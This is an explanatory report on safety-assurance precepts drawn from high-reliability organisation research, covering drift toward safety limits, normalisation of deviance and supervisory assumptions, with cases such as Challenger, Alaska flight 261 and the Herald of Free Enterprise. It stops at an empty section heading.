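# Human-human assurance precepts for safety-critical operations: drift, monitoring, near-misses and the supervision of AI-enabled systems

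## Where the precepts come from and what they ask

Assurance is the work of giving justified confidence that an operation or system is safe enough to run. In human-human assurance, people do this by supervising, checking and reporting on other people's work. Navies, air traffic services and nuclear utilities have relied on it for decades, and research on these organisations has produced a number of precepts, or short working rules for assurance. Four of these precepts are that an organisation should anticipate drift in its everyday practice, treat its assumptions about supervision as provisional, monitor work as people actually do it, and learn from near-misses, which are events in which recovery or luck prevented harm.

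A landing on an aircraft carrier shows how dense this checking can become. Cables across the deck stop the incoming aircraft, and the crew must set each of four arresting-gear engines to suit its speed and weight. An engine set for too heavy an aircraft can pull the tailhook out, while one set for too light an aircraft can let it roll slowly off the end of the deck into the sea. *The Self-Designing High-Reliability Organization* (Rochlin, La Porte and Roberts, 1987) describes how the US Navy guards against both errors. Separate teams set the four engines by hand in different compartments, so only an error in the tower could put all four wrong, and the tower has further cross-checks. Two stations repeat the settings, and as many as a dozen people around the ship may be monitoring the same communications net. Experienced crew members listen mainly for departures from the routine they expect.

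Junior sailors also check their superiors. Even the most junior sailor on the flight deck has the authority and the duty to suspend flying immediately, without asking a superior. Officers may criticise the decision afterwards, but they do not punish the sailor for being wrong.

By April 1987 the USS *Enterprise* had taken 250,000 arrested landings, or about a million engine settings, with no recorded loss of an aircraft to a setting error. For the whole fleet, Rochlin and colleagues estimated about one serious uncorrected error per million settings, based on experienced chiefs' recollection of six or seven in twenty years. The Navy did not require crews to report wrong settings that someone corrected in time, so nobody knew how often the cross-checks had been needed.

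This kind of assurance is much older than the term for it. *Assurance of Safety-Critical AI-Enabled Capabilities* (preprint, July 2026) distinguishes three overlapping periods of reform. It dates "human-human organisational assurance" to about 1980 to 2000 and software assurance to about 2000 to 2020. Since then attention has moved to AI-enabled systems, in which a machine-learned component makes or influences decisions that matter for safety. The preprint draws 20 precepts in all from the three traditions. The main research describing the human-human tradition dates almost entirely from the first period, and much of it began on carriers like the *Enterprise*.

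### The Berkeley project

In the mid-1980s a small group at the University of California, Berkeley, began studying organisations that had avoided disasters despite seeming likely to have them. Todd La Porte was a political scientist and former Marine Corps attack pilot, Gene Rochlin had trained as a physicist, and Karlene Roberts studied organisational behaviour. Karl Weick, then at the University of Texas, soon joined them. The sociologist Charles Perrow had argued in *Normal Accidents* (1984) that some accidents in complex, tightly connected systems are unavoidable, and the Berkeley group wanted to know why certain organisations had fewer of them than his theory would suggest. Sources differ slightly on when the work began. APSF (2003), the newsletter of an American foundation for patient safety in anaesthesia, gives 1984, while *The legacy of the theory of high reliability organizations*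 (Bourrier, 2011) puts the start two or three years after Perrow's book.

They called these high-reliability organisations (HROs), meaning organisations that run hazardous operations at a high tempo with very few serious failures. In *Advancing Organizational Reliability*, Roberts names the three that the group studied as the Navy's Nimitz-class carriers, the Federal Aviation Administration's air traffic control system, and Pacific Gas and Electric's Diablo Canyon nuclear power plant in California. By Bourrier's account, the group studied the utility's electricity grid first and the nuclear plant later. The group also followed the *Enterprise*, a ship older than the Nimitz class. The work began with a one-day workshop aboard the carrier USS *Carl Vinson*, where managers from all three organisations concluded that they faced much the same problems.

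Three senior researchers conducted an intensive case study of two carriers over three years, going to sea for five to ten days at a time. One might work on the deck while another watched the bridge and a third learned from the tower how to launch and recover aircraft. They typed up field notes every few hours when the pace of operations allowed. Roberts recalls that formal interviews and questionnaires were of little use at first, because researchers have to know roughly what is going on before they know what to ask.

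Long stays on board let the group see practices that no manual contained, but the findings have limits. The researchers chose organisations that they already believed to be highly reliable and did not compare them with a matched set of less reliable ones. They studied parts of organisations, such as flight operations, rather than the whole ship or the Navy. They also did not know the history of what they saw, so some of the routines they recorded may have been leftovers that no longer contributed to safety.

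What counts as an HRO has been a matter of dispute ever since. Rochlin offered the clearest answer in 1993, with six criteria that Roberts still regards as drawing fairly clear boundaries:

1. The organisation must maintain a high level of reliability or safety if it is to be allowed to go on with its work.
2. It must also deliver the capability, performance and service that the public or the market expects.
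3. Because an error could have such grave consequences, it cannot easily trade a little safety for a little more capacity.
4. It is therefore reluctant to learn its main tasks by trial and error, since the first error might be the last trial.
5. Its technology and surroundings are complex enough that it must manage them actively in real time, and stay flexible enough to meet events it can foresee only in outline.
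6. Others will judge it to have failed if it does not perform at a high level, and they will notice a decline in safety or service almost immediately.

The criteria describe the demands on an organisation and how it has to work under them. None sets an accident rate that it must beat. Rochlin worried that the HRO label suggested an organisation had reached a fixed standard, and thought "reliability-seeking" might have been a better term. The group also used the label more strictly than many later users, who apply it to almost any organisation whose work puts people at risk. Bourrier notes that the group never considered NASA an HRO.

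The safety limit is the point beyond which an operation can no longer be relied on to avoid an accident, and its exact position is usually unknown. The accepted margin is the closest an organisation allows itself to get to that limit. This margin differed between two of the original cases. Civil air traffic controllers kept a wide margin through fixed rules, such as five miles between aircraft, that erred broadly on the side of safety. Carrier crews worked much closer to the limit, because flying fewer aircraft more slowly would have been safer but would have made the ship less useful in a war. Both kinds of organisation had good records, so an organisation can be highly reliable without staying far from danger.

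The Berkeley researchers described what reliable organisations do, but they did not write precepts. "Making things work better was not the reason for our being there," Rochlin wrote in 1996, and the group left managers, operators and regulators to decide whether to use its findings. The advice that other organisations should follow these practices came largely from later work.

### The five principles

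In the most influential restatement, published in 1999, Weick, Kathleen Sutcliffe and David Obstfeld asked what people in effective HROs do from moment to moment to keep small errors from growing into catastrophes. They identified five processes that together produce "collective mindfulness", a shared awareness of detail and the capacity to act on it. Weick and Sutcliffe later turned these processes into principles for managers in general. The principles are still in use, and the International Federation of Air Traffic Controllers' Associations (IFATCA, 2025) compares them with current practice in control centres.

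Preoccupation with failure means treating any lapse as a possible symptom of something wrong with the whole system. The Field Guide's *Organizing for High Reliability*, a summary of the 1999 paper, describes a sailor who reported losing a tool. The report led to every aircraft being grounded, and the sailor was commended for making it. The principle also applies to success, because a long run without accidents can make people complacent.

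Reluctance to simplify concerns the explanations people accept. Everyone has to ignore most of what they see to get any work done, and the danger is that they ignore something important. According to *Organizing for Reliable Work*, a handout from the Finnish transport agency Traficom, staff at Diablo Canyon remind themselves that they have neither experienced nor deduced every way their plant could fail.

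Sensitivity to operations means paying close attention to front-line work. In the organisations Roberts studied, managers left operational decisions to people near the task, but kept watching those decisions and stepped in when they saw something about to go wrong.

An organisation committed to resilience expects some errors to get through and works out how to contain them and recover. Weick reports a rule from research on carrier flight operations: people who avoid accidents never get into anything without making sure they have a way out. Carriers apply the same rule to staffing, so most officers could take over several jobs besides their own in an emergency.

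The fifth principle, deference to expertise, was first called underspecification of structures. Decisions move to whoever knows most about the problem at hand, whatever that person's rank, as with the junior sailor who can halt flying. In *Managing the Unexpected*, Weick and Sutcliffe (2007) examine a case where this deference was absent, the Cerro Grande fire of May 2000. A crew had lit a planned burn of 300 acres at Bandelier National Monument in New Mexico to clear dangerous undergrowth. At three in the morning the burn boss, the person in charge on the mountain, asked a regional dispatcher for twenty fresh firefighters. The dispatcher, who could not see the fire, replied that the request would have to wait for a supervisor who came in at seven. The fire escaped that afternoon and eventually covered 48,000 acres, destroyed 235 homes and did about $1 billion of damage.

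### From the principles to the four precepts

The four precepts do not correspond one to one with the five principles. The matching below is an interpretation, and neither the Berkeley group nor Weick and Sutcliffe proposed it. Some links follow the original texts closely, while others require more inference.

Anticipating drift rests on preoccupation with failure, particularly its concern with the liabilities of success. Drift is the gradual movement of everyday practice toward the safety limit, by steps that each seem reasonable. Weick and Sutcliffe list the temptation to reduce margins of safety among these liabilities, which is very close to the precept. The carrier research describes one such step. To save money, the Navy cut one ship's training period before deployment by "only" two weeks. The crew had to finish its training in the middle of a demanding exercise, and the referees adapted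 their evaluation to compensate. The crew passed, although Rochlin and colleagues thought the risks were visibly higher. The cut would become drift if its success were used to justify a second one.

The precept on supervision applies reluctance to simplify to the checks themselves. A supervisory assumption is something a supervisor takes to be true about the work or its checks without confirming it each time. The link between precept and principle is the loosest of the four because the principle was framed for hazards and situations in general, but the attitude is the same. According to the University of Michigan's *Managing the Unexpected*, managers in HROs keep revising their information and are often suspicious of first impressions. At Cerro Grande, people relied on assumptions that nobody had revisited. The burn boss rated the difficulty of the burn on a scale posted on the internet,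 which was the wrong one, and nobody at the five federal wildland fire agencies had noticed. The correct scale would have rated the burn as moderately to highly complex, and the burn boss was not qualified to direct a high-complexity burn. The ratings were also weeks old when the crew lit the fire, and policy probably did not require anyone to redo them. The park staff also assumed that the reserve crews named in their plan would come when called, but the dispatch office understood the policy to release them only after a fire had escaped.

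The monitoring precept follows almost directly from sensitivity to operations. It also requires monitoring to be regular, and often to include leading indicators, which are measures that change before an accident happens, such as the share of required checks that people complete. At Cerro Grande, the number of rested firefighters on the mountain would have been one such indicator. Around midnight the burn boss sent an exhausted crew home, which left six people to hold the fire. It is unclear whether the dispatcher knew this when the call came three hours later.

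The precept of learning from near-misses again reflects preoccupation with failure. It matches Weick and Sutcliffe almost verbatim, as they write that HROs work through a near-miss for what it can teach. The corrected settings on the *Enterprise* suggest that even an admired organisation may do this only in part. The crew handled each of these near-misses well on the spot, but it then disappeared from the record.

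Two principles, resilience and deference to expertise, have no precept of their own. Resilience matters mostly once the four precepts have failed to prevent trouble. Deference to expertise is closer to a condition for the other rules to work, because monitoring and reporting achieve little if the person who notices a problem has to wait for permission to mention it. But deference can also weaken monitoring. Paul Gleason, who took over at Cerro Grande on the Friday morning, was a legend among wildland firefighters. Weick and Sutcliffe raise the possibility, which they call remote, that others watched the fire less closely because they trusted Gleason to see whatever was there.

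## Anticipating drift toward a safety limit

The Navy's cut to a carrier crew's training was a small step of the kind that can build into drift. Jens Rasmussen, who studied industrial risk at Risø National Laboratory in Denmark, gave the best-known explanation of why such steps tend to accumulate in one direction. He argued in *Risk management in a dynamic society* (1997) that ordinary work produces drift in an organisation under steady pressure to save money and effort. If he is right, managers should look for drift while everything still seems to be going well.

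### Three boundaries and two gradients

Rasmussen argued that no procedure can foresee every local circumstance, so workers always have some freedom over how and when they do a task, and in practice they never follow instructions to the letter. Civil servants can strike by working exactly to rule. Researchers had repeatedly found that even nuclear power plant operators modified their instructions, for reasons that made sense given the workload and the time available. After an accident, investigators can therefore easily find someone who broke a formal rule by following established practice.

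For this reason, Rasmussen thought that lists of errors and violations explained little. He instead described the space in which people are free to work, which is enclosed by three boundaries. The first is the boundary of economic failure, beyond which the operation costs more than the organisation can sustain. The second is the boundary of unacceptable workload, beyond which the operation demands more than the staff can give. The third, the boundary of functionally acceptable performance, is the safety limit. The organisation's current way of working is a point inside these boundaries, and later writers call that point the operating point.

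The operating point is always moving a little, because conditions differ from day to day and people try out better ways of doing the job. Rasmussen compared these local variations to Brownian motion, the random jostling of molecules in a gas. On their own they would have no overall direction, but two gradients give them one. Managers supply a cost gradient by favouring whatever is cheaper or faster, and workers discover an effort gradient for themselves. Suppose a crew can inspect a pump in forty minutes, or in thirty if it leaves one cover on. On a busy night someone leaves the cover on, the pump runs well, and the crew gets home earlier. People now know the shorter inspection is an option, and before long the schedule may depend on it. Many such choices move the operating point away from the economic and workload boundaries and toward the safety limit, even if nobody is careless or wants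 less safety.

Layered defences make drift toward a safety limit hard to see. Hazardous plants have several defences so that no single failure can cause a disaster, but this also means that someone who weakens one defence sees no bad result. How far one department can safely go also depends on which defences other departments have weakened, and people busy with their own work rarely know that. Rasmussen's example was the Zeebrugge ferry disaster, where decisions in separate parts of a shipping company combined to make a capsize possible. Rasmussen concluded that, under strong cost pressure, layered defences are likely to degrade over time until a normal variation in one person's work triggers an accident. Preventing that particular act would achieve little, because another would probably trigger an accident later.

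The evidence behind the 1997 model is mostly field studies and accident reports. Rasmussen read the court reports on Bhopal, Flixborough, Zeebrugge and Chernobyl as showing a gradual migration toward an accident rather than a coincidence of independent failures. This reading is plausible, but it works backwards from disasters. The model's boundaries have no units, and Rasmussen did not track an organisation's position over time.

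### How the accepted margin moves

Patient safety researcher Richard Cook worked with Rasmussen to add the accepted margin to the model as another line, inside the safety limit. According to *Going solid* (Cook and Rasmussen, 2005), deliberately crossing this line violates the organisation's social norms, while people who find they have crossed it by mistake hurry back and often call the episode a near-miss. Staying far from the limit is expensive and tiring, so many organisations operate close to the accepted margin most of the time.

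The line can also move. A painful, well-publicised accident usually brings it inward in one step. During a long quiet period it tends to creep outward, because people test it by working slightly beyond it, which Cook and Rasmussen call "flirting with the margin". Usually nothing happens, since the limit is still some distance away, and the organisation comes to accept what people have been doing. Brooker (2014) reports Cook's remark that repeated success makes the existing margin look too conservative.

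Suppose the safety limit is at 100 on some scale, the accepted margin is at 80, and practice runs 2 units past the margin, at 82. After each quarter without an accident, the organisation moves the margin towards the limit by half of that excess, or 1 unit, and practice also moves 1 unit, staying 2 units past the margin.

| Quarters without an accident | Accepted margin | Usual practice | Practice past the current margin | Practice past the original margin |
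|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80 | 82 | 2 | 2 |
| 4 | 84 | 86 | 2 | 6 |
| 8 | 88 | 90 | 2 | 10 |
| 12 | 92 | 94 | 2 | 14 |
| 18 | 98 | 100 | 2 | 20 |

Practice reaches the limit after 18 quarters, or four and a half years. If the organisation keeps the margin fixed at 80, practice stays at 82 indefinitely, even though people break the rule by the same amount. With a limit *L*, a starting margin *M*, an excess *e* and a share *k* of that excess absorbed each quarter, practice takes (*L* − *M* − *e*) / (*k* × *e*) quarters to reach the limit. Doubling the excess to 4 units shortens the time to 8 quarters.

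The fourth column never changes. A manager who checks practice against the current rule finds the same small excess every quarter, and one who compares it with last year's practice finds a change of only 4 units each year. Only a comparison with the original margin shows the total movement. The numbers are invented, and a real organisation rarely knows where its 100 is.

Day-to-day variation means that practice reaches the limit sooner. If practice swings 3 units either side of its usual level, it first touches the limit after 15 quarters. If the swing grew to 15 units, it could touch the limit after 3. Cook and Rasmussen were particularly worried about conditions that suddenly make these swings larger. They borrowed the phrase "going solid" from nuclear power slang for a boiler that has filled completely with water and become hard to control. Their example is a large American hospital in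 which every bed was full. Surgeons were finishing an operation, but the patient could not go to the recovery room because someone there was waiting for an intensive care bed. The patient in that bed was well enough for an ordinary ward, but the ward bed was still occupied by a man who was ready to go home, and the relative collecting him was late, which held up the operating theatre. The hospital ran like this for about five weeks.

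Cook and Rasmussen claim that HROs avoid much of this by keeping their margins relatively fixed and deliberately restricting how far the operating point moves. People in these organisations also share an accurate idea of where that point is. The claim fits the carriers, which had a good record while working close to the limit, because a fixed margin can be narrow. But Cook and Rasmussen present it as a hallmark of HROs without measuring margins in any of them. They also note that regulators usually oversee such organisations closely, so outside enforcement may account for some of the stability.

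Morrison and Wears tested whether Rasmussen's argument is coherent by turning his verbal description into a system dynamics model, a computer simulation of quantities that build up or run down over time and the feedback loops that connect them. Their simulated organisation is under pressure to improve its performance, and its boundary of acceptable performance can drift. In a variety of scenarios it behaved as Rasmussen had described, operating close to the margin and ending up at very high risk of catastrophic failure. Further runs pointed to some ways of making it safer. Because the modellers built in the forces that Rasmussen had proposed, the simulations show that these forces are enough to produce drift, but not how often or how fast real organisations drift.

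Marais and Leveson's *Archetypes for Organisational Safety* uses the same technique to describe common flaws in safety culture as recurring patterns of feedback. These feedback loops can extend beyond the organisation. As failures become rarer, a regulator may come to trust the operator and agree to relax some protections, just when the operator is moving closer to the limit.

### O-rings and foam

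The most detailed account of a shifting standard concerns the space shuttle *Challenger*, lost in January 1986 when rubber O-rings failed to seal a joint in one of its booster rockets. The design allowed for no damage to these rings, but according to *Rasmussen and practical drift*, a teaching page on risk, they had been damaged on 14 of the 24 earlier flights. In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996, reissued 2015), the sociologist Diane Vaughan examined how NASA came to accept this damage. Her book popularized the phrase "normalization of deviance", the process by which people come to see a departure from a standard as normal because nothing bad followed.

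Drift at NASA followed a regular sequence. Engineers found a sign of possible danger, officially acknowledged it, reviewed the evidence and officially accepted the risk, and the shuttle flew. When worse damage turned up later, they compared it with the damage the previous review had accepted rather than with the original design requirement. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003) likens NASA's accumulated engineering experience to an elastic waistband that expanded to hold larger and larger deviations.

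The evidence looked much less clear at the time than it does now. In *System Effects*, Vaughan gives three reasons. Signals were often mixed, because a flight with damage might be followed by several with little or none, which persuaded engineers that they had fixed the problem. Other signals seemed weak because they arose in such unusual circumstances. In January 1985 a shuttle launched after three exceptionally cold nights on the pad, and hot gas eroded the primary O-ring and reached the backup. The engineers realised that they needed data on cold weather, but the backup was undamaged and such cold seemed unlikely to return, so the work had low priority. They still had no test data on cold and erosion on the eve of *Challenger*'s last launch, when the temperature had become a concern. Finally, some signals came so often that they became routine.

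The joint's official classification changed along with these beliefs. NASA had classed the joint as Criticality 1, its highest ranking for the consequences of failure. It later moved the joint to a lower category for parts with a backup, and a month before the accident it closed the problem out of the reporting system.

Foam loss followed a similar course before the loss of *Columbia* in 2003. Insulating foam came off the left bipod ramp, a part of the external fuel tank, on about 10 percent of the flights for which visible evidence exists. The original design had not allowed for foam strikes either, but damage to the shuttle's heat tiles was so common that NASA budgeted for replacing them. Managers came to regard foam as a maintenance problem and described new strikes as "in-family", meaning within past experience. In October 2002 a large piece hit one of the boosters. Managers gave this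 event a lower status than earlier ones and postponed the deadline for dealing with it until after *Columbia*'s next flight.

On that flight, a piece of foam struck the left wing 82 seconds after launch. Engineers asked three times for in-orbit images of the damage but never got them. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board found that managers had "gradually become inured" to foam loss, and that engineers had to prove the situation was unsafe, when the normal requirement was to prove it was safe.

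NASA stopped flying, sometimes for months, over problems it recognised as serious, including cracks in a fuel duct. So general indifference to safety is a poor explanation for the two accidents. Vaughan puts more weight on a culture that treated schedules and costs as part of doing the job well, and on what she calls structural secrecy. Everyone at the agency knew about the O-rings and the foam. But the senior officials who reviewed each launch depended on the project teams for their analysis, so they mostly relayed judgements the teams had already made.

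After *Challenger*, NASA moved or retired the managers responsible, recorded all anomalies, introduced trend analysis and created a central safety office. But the office never received the direct authority over other safety staff that the investigators had recommended, and safety offices at individual centres got their money from the activities they were supposed to oversee. Budget decisions by the White House and Congress also undermined some of the improvements. Recording anomalies was evidently not enough when the people reading the records judged them against recent experience.

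According to *Critical Issues in the History of Spaceflight*, a NASA history volume, Vaughan largely wrote the chapter of the *Columbia* investigators' report that compares the two accidents. The documents on flight reviews and changing risk categories are good evidence that standards moved, but the explanation of why they moved comes largely from her, so the investigators' agreement with it is weaker support than it appears.

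### Practical drift in the Black Hawk shootdown

In 1994 two US Air Force F-15 fighters patrolling a no-fly zone over northern Iraq shot down two US Army Black Hawk helicopters, killing all 26 people aboard. The pilots had mistaken them for Iraqi Hind helicopters. The equipment that should have identified the Black Hawks as friendly had partly failed, communication with controllers aboard a radar aircraft was poor, and the different American forces in the area did not coordinate well.

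Scott Snook, a former military engineer who became an organisational theorist, studied the accident in *Friendly Fire* (2000). He called what had happened beforehand "practical drift", the slow separation of what people do from what the written procedures require. The Maritime Safety Innovation Lab's *The Anatomy of Drift* summarises this as local units adapting central rules to suit their surroundings. A practice that works becomes legitimate through repetition, and after a while nobody remarks on it.

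In practical drift, people move away from a written rule that stays the same, whereas in the shuttle cases NASA's official standard itself changed, and reviewers approved each step. An auditor who compared NASA's conduct with its latest approved standard could have found no deviation. The auditor might catch practical drift, but only by watching the work, because the paperwork would still look right.

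Rasmussen's picture of one point moving toward one limit also fits the shootdown less well. Several units can each develop a local practice that works on its own, without any of them coming close to a limit of its own. The danger arises when the units meet and expect each other to follow the written plan.

### Drift into failure at Alaska Airlines

Both kinds of movement may have contributed to the crash of Alaska Airlines flight 261 off California in 2000. Dekker, in *Why we need new accident models*, uses it as the main example of "drift into failure", meaning drift that ends in an accident. The aircraft, an MD-80, adjusted its horizontal tail with a nut that moved along a large screw. Grease protected the thread from wear. When the thread finally gave way, the aircraft became uncontrollable.

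In the mid-1960s, the manufacturer recommended greasing this assembly every 300 to 350 flight hours on the DC-9, the MD-80's predecessor. Over the following decades, committees of manufacturers, airlines and regulators revised the maintenance guidance, and the interval grew.

| Year | Greasing interval, flight hours | Increase on the previous interval | Multiple of the original 300 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
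| Mid-1960s | 300–350 | – | 1 |
| 1985 | 700 | 133% | 2.3 |
| 1987 | 1,000 | 43% | 3.3 |
| 1991 | 1,200 | 20% | 4.0 |
| 1994 | 1,600 | 33% | 5.3 |
| 1996 | about 2,550 | 59% | 8.5 |

Some steps were indirect. Greasing was tied to a general maintenance check, so when the airline did that check less often, it also greased the screw less often. In 1996 the requirement changed from a number of flight hours to once every eight months, which made it harder to compare with the old figure. Dekker points out that each extension brought immediate, easily measured savings, while nobody could readily say how much it had reduced safety.

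The official interval was only part of the problem, because investigators found no sign that mechanics had greased the recovered screw adequately at the last scheduled service. It may have gone more than 5,000 hours without fresh grease. Mechanics often did this job at night from the basket of a lift truck, sometimes in the rain, reaching through panels with barely enough room for one hand. They had no particular reason to report these conditions, because they were normal for the job.

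The manufacturer recommended a separate check of thread wear every 3,600 hours. Alaska extended its interval from 5,000 hours in 1985 to about 9,550 in 1996. At the accident aircraft's last check, in 1997, the play between nut and screw was at the permitted maximum of 0.040 inches. Replacement parts were not in stock. Six days and several shift changes later, a second measurement gave a better result, and the airline returned the aircraft to service. Nobody was required to record these measurements, so there was no history from which to judge how quickly the thread was wearing.

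### A procedure for anticipating drift

These researchers' accounts support a five-step checklist, though none of them wrote one. An organisation cannot apply it to every rule, so it makes most sense for the few limits where a mistake could kill people or destroy the operation.

1. **Name the limit.** Write down what would actually go wrong, in physical terms if possible, and how anyone knows where that point lies. For the MD-80 it was the amount of wear at which the nut would no longer hold the screw. If nobody knows where the limit is, record that too, and name the test that would help. Also list the other defences that this one relies on, and check that they still work.

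2. **Name the pressures.** Ask who saves time, money or effort when practice moves. An airline gains flying hours from a longer interval, and a tired mechanic gains from a shorter job. Management can influence these pressures but rarely has full control over them. Craner (2024), in *TAKE FIVE for Safety*, a briefing on the model for a US national laboratory, describes mission success as an "acute" motivator, so the people who want to finish the job will usually make themselves heard without any help.

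3. **Record the original standard.** Keep the first figure, its date, its units and the reasons for it where later decision-makers will see them. The original may well have been wrong. Within a year of the first DC-9 flights the manufacturer was already receiving reports of more thread wear than it had predicted. A later change may therefore be an improvement, but people can judge that only if they know what they are changing and why someone chose it. When a new standard uses different units, convert it back into the old ones.

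4. **Compare today's practice with that original.** Do this at fixed intervals and whenever someone proposes a change. Each proposal should state the total movement so far as well as the latest step: in 1996, an interval 8.5 times the first one as well as an increase of 59 percent. Someone also has to find out what people really do, since the official figure may describe work that no longer happens. Indicators and charts can help with this, but they too need the original standard as their reference.

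5. **Decide who may move the margin, and on what evidence.** The person who gains from a change should not be able to approve it alone. A run without accidents should not count as sufficient evidence, because an organisation that is drifting will have one too until the day it reaches the limit. Temporary exceptions should expire unless someone renews them. Moving back toward safety should be much easier, in the way that any sailor on a carrier's deck can stop flying.

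The last step is probably the hardest. Alaska's regulator agreed to the longer intervals between wear checks, and NASA's launch reviews had several levels and were designed to be adversarial. Outside approval helps only if the approvers have their own information and enough authority and money to act on it.

The choice of baseline can also change how large the drift appears. Alaska's final interval of 9,550 hours between wear checks was about 2.7 times the manufacturer's recommended 3,600 hours, but almost four times the 2,500 hours that had earlier separated the airline's general maintenance checks. Both comparisons show a large change, but a team that picks its baseline after seeing the result could make a smaller change look alarming or trivial.

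### Is drift visible only in hindsight?

Hindsight is one of the strongest reasons to be careful with the concept of drift, as Dekker, who did much to popularise it, points out. After an aircraft has crashed, investigators know which of many maintenance decisions to trace back, and those decisions look like steps toward disaster. The people making them saw a series of reasonable adjustments. The *Columbia* investigators accepted a similar point about the physicist Richard Feynman's comparison of flying the shuttle with known faults to Russian roulette. They thought the comparison was possible only in hindsight, because NASA's staff had not believed they were risking a catastrophe each time.

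*Challenger*, *Columbia*, the Black Hawks and flight 261 are also a biased sample. They are famous because they ended badly, and these accounts include no comparison group of organisations that relaxed a standard for years without harm. There must be a great many. *The Safety Space and Practical Drift* (Baron, 2016) tells aviation operators that the space between normal performance and an accident is quite wide, which would explain why most departures from a rule have no consequences. Without a count of the harmless cases, nobody can calculate the chance that a given drift will end in an accident.

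Many adaptations are also useful. *Rasmussen and practical drift* reports Dekker's view that a safe outcome may follow as many deviations from procedure as an accident does. It also quotes the safety researcher Erik Hollnagel, who thinks varied performance normally produces a "drift to success" as people learn to handle uncertainty. An organisation that treated every departure from its original rules as a danger would discard much of what its staff had learned, and might teach them to hide what they do.

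These objections refute a crude version of the precept, which treats any gap between rule and practice as a warning. They are weaker against Rasmussen's version, because he also believed that people have to adapt and did not want managers to fight every deviation. He preferred to identify the limits of safe operation, make them visible to the people doing the work, and let those people learn to cope near them.

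Rasmussen thought the usual alternatives were weaker. If managers widen the margin, people are likely to adapt and use up the extra room. The change can even make things worse if it leaves less space for recovery or makes the loss of control more sudden. Safety campaigns can counter the cost gradient, but only while they continue. He suggested that working close to a known limit might be safer than relying on a generous margin that erodes unpredictably.

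How far this answers the hindsight objection depends on whether people could have found the limit beforehand. For flight 261, a gauge measured the wear directly, the manual gave a maximum, and a simple log would have shown how fast the wear was approaching it. NASA could also have learned more than it did. Foam had come off repeatedly, but NASA flew without testing what bipod foam would do to the leading edge of a wing. People could have noticed that these measurements were missing without foreseeing either accident.

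Drift is harder to anticipate in the hospital. Cook and Rasmussen acknowledge that only accidents give unambiguous information about where the limit is, and in 2005 they found little or no work on locating an organisation's current position. *Toward Operationalizing Rasmussen* (Krasnovsky, 2026) describes a similar difficulty in software operations. Many useful measures there are shares of a total, so one can rise because another has fallen, and a standard alarm may not distinguish a harmless trade-off from growing risk. The software also changes so often that a fixed baseline can be out of date before a rare failure tests it.

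The shootdown over Iraq is an even harder case, because the danger lay in how several units' practices combined, which no gauge measures. When the limit is this hard to see, an organisation can still track how far practice has moved from its original standard and ask why. Most of the changes will probably be harmless, and experienced people will have to spend time working out which are not.

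## Treating assumptions about supervision as provisional

A fixed margin is of little use unless someone notices when practice crosses it. No supervisor can watch everything, so supervisors have to make assumptions. A ship's master assumes that an officer has checked the car deck, and the officer assumes that a sailor is on the way to shut the doors. An organisation that follows this precept treats such assumptions as provisional. It writes down the ones that matter most and regularly looks for signs that they are no longer true.

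An assumption about supervision is often correct when someone first makes it. Later, the people who understood a check move to other jobs, or a tighter schedule leaves no time for it. The supervisor may not hear about this, because many organisations ask staff to report problems but not to confirm that everything is normal. Silence can then mean that all is well, or that the person who should have spoken is busy, absent or sure that somebody else has dealt with the problem. After a few hundred uneventful days, supervisors can easily take silence as confirmation that all is well.

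An assumption about supervision can become false while the supervisor still appears to respond. Kelly and McDermid's *A Systematic Approach to Safety Case Maintenance* gives the example of a warning buzzer in British train cabs. The argument that the trains are safe assumes that drivers will notice the buzzer and act on it. If it sounds more often than necessary, drivers may learn to cancel it by instinct and carry on as if nothing had happened. The assumption would then be false, even though the buzzer still works and the driver still presses the button.

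### The *Herald of Free Enterprise*

On 6 March 1987 the car ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise* left Zeebrugge in Belgium for Dover with its bow doors open. Water flooded the car deck, and the ship capsized within minutes of clearing the harbour. The official inquiry under Mr Justice Sheen had confirmed 188 deaths when it reported that September. *Flooding and capsize of ro-ro passenger ferry Herald of Free Enterprise*, a summary by Britain's Marine Accident Investigation Branch (MAIB), which was set up as a result of the inquiry, gives the death toll as 193.

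The assistant bosun, whose job was to close the doors, was asleep in his cabin. The bosun had been on the car deck near the doors but did not regard closing them as his duty. A written instruction required the officer in charge of loading to make sure the doors were secure when the ship left port. Officers took this to mean checking that someone was at the controls, ready to close them. That evening the chief officer thought he saw the assistant bosun coming, and left for the bridge. The master, David Lewry, could not see the doors from there.

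Lewry had no reason to expect a report. The company's standing orders told heads of department to tell the master about anything that would make the ship unready for sea. If the master heard nothing by sailing time, he was to assume that the ship was ready. This arrangement depended on someone noticing that the doors were open, and the man most likely to notice was asleep. Sheen thought the order was best read as dealing with defects, but masters had come to treat the absence of a report as proof that everything was in order, which he called "a very dangerous assumption".

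Staffing and workload had weakened the assumption. The company assigned one fewer deck officer to the Zeebrugge route than to the shorter Calais route, and it expected the loading officer to be on the bridge at about the time the doors had to close. Closing them took less than three minutes, but officers felt under pressure to leave as soon as loading finished. The ship's senior master had also complained about turnover. Between September 1986 and late January 1987, 36 deck officers had served on the *Herald*, so many of them had little time to learn how its crew worked.

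There had been clear warnings. The inquiry heard of at least five earlier occasions on which one of the company's ships had gone to sea with its bow or stern doors open. In 1983 the assistant bosun of a sister ship, the *Pride of Free Enterprise*, had also apparently fallen asleep. Managers knew about some of these incidents but did not tell the other masters. Lewry testified that if he had known, he would have required a report that the doors were shut. Sheen accepted that this was possible but pointed out that the masters who did know had not changed their orders.

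The earlier ships survived partly because their circumstances were different. At Zeebrugge the crew had to fill ballast tanks to lower the *Herald*'s bow to the loading ramp, and the bow was still low when the ship picked up speed. Rasmussen's diagram of the accident includes the ship's transfer to Zeebrugge and the design of the berth there. A practice that ships had survived elsewhere was much more dangerous on this route, and no one could have learned that from the earlier safe returns.

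In 1985 the master of the *Pride* suggested putting indicator lights on the bridge to show whether the doors were closed. Some managers made fun of the idea. One wrote that they could assume the man who shut the doors would tell the bridge about any problem, an assumption that failed two years later. The company fitted lights to its other ships within days of the disaster. Sheen thought lights might well have prevented it if managers had taken the suggestion seriously in 1985.

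If the rules had required a positive report, the master would have waited to hear that the doors were shut instead of taking silence to mean that they were. With the assistant bosun asleep, no one could honestly have made that report. But someone can still give a positive report out of habit, or after seeing a colleague walk toward the controls. An indicator light depends less on what people remember or believe, provided that its sensor detects a fully closed door and that a broken circuit never shows as "shut". A report and a light together are a stronger safeguard than either alone. Later rules required both, and BTW Media, an online outlet, reports that international amendments called for fail-safe door indicators.

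### From assumption to indicator

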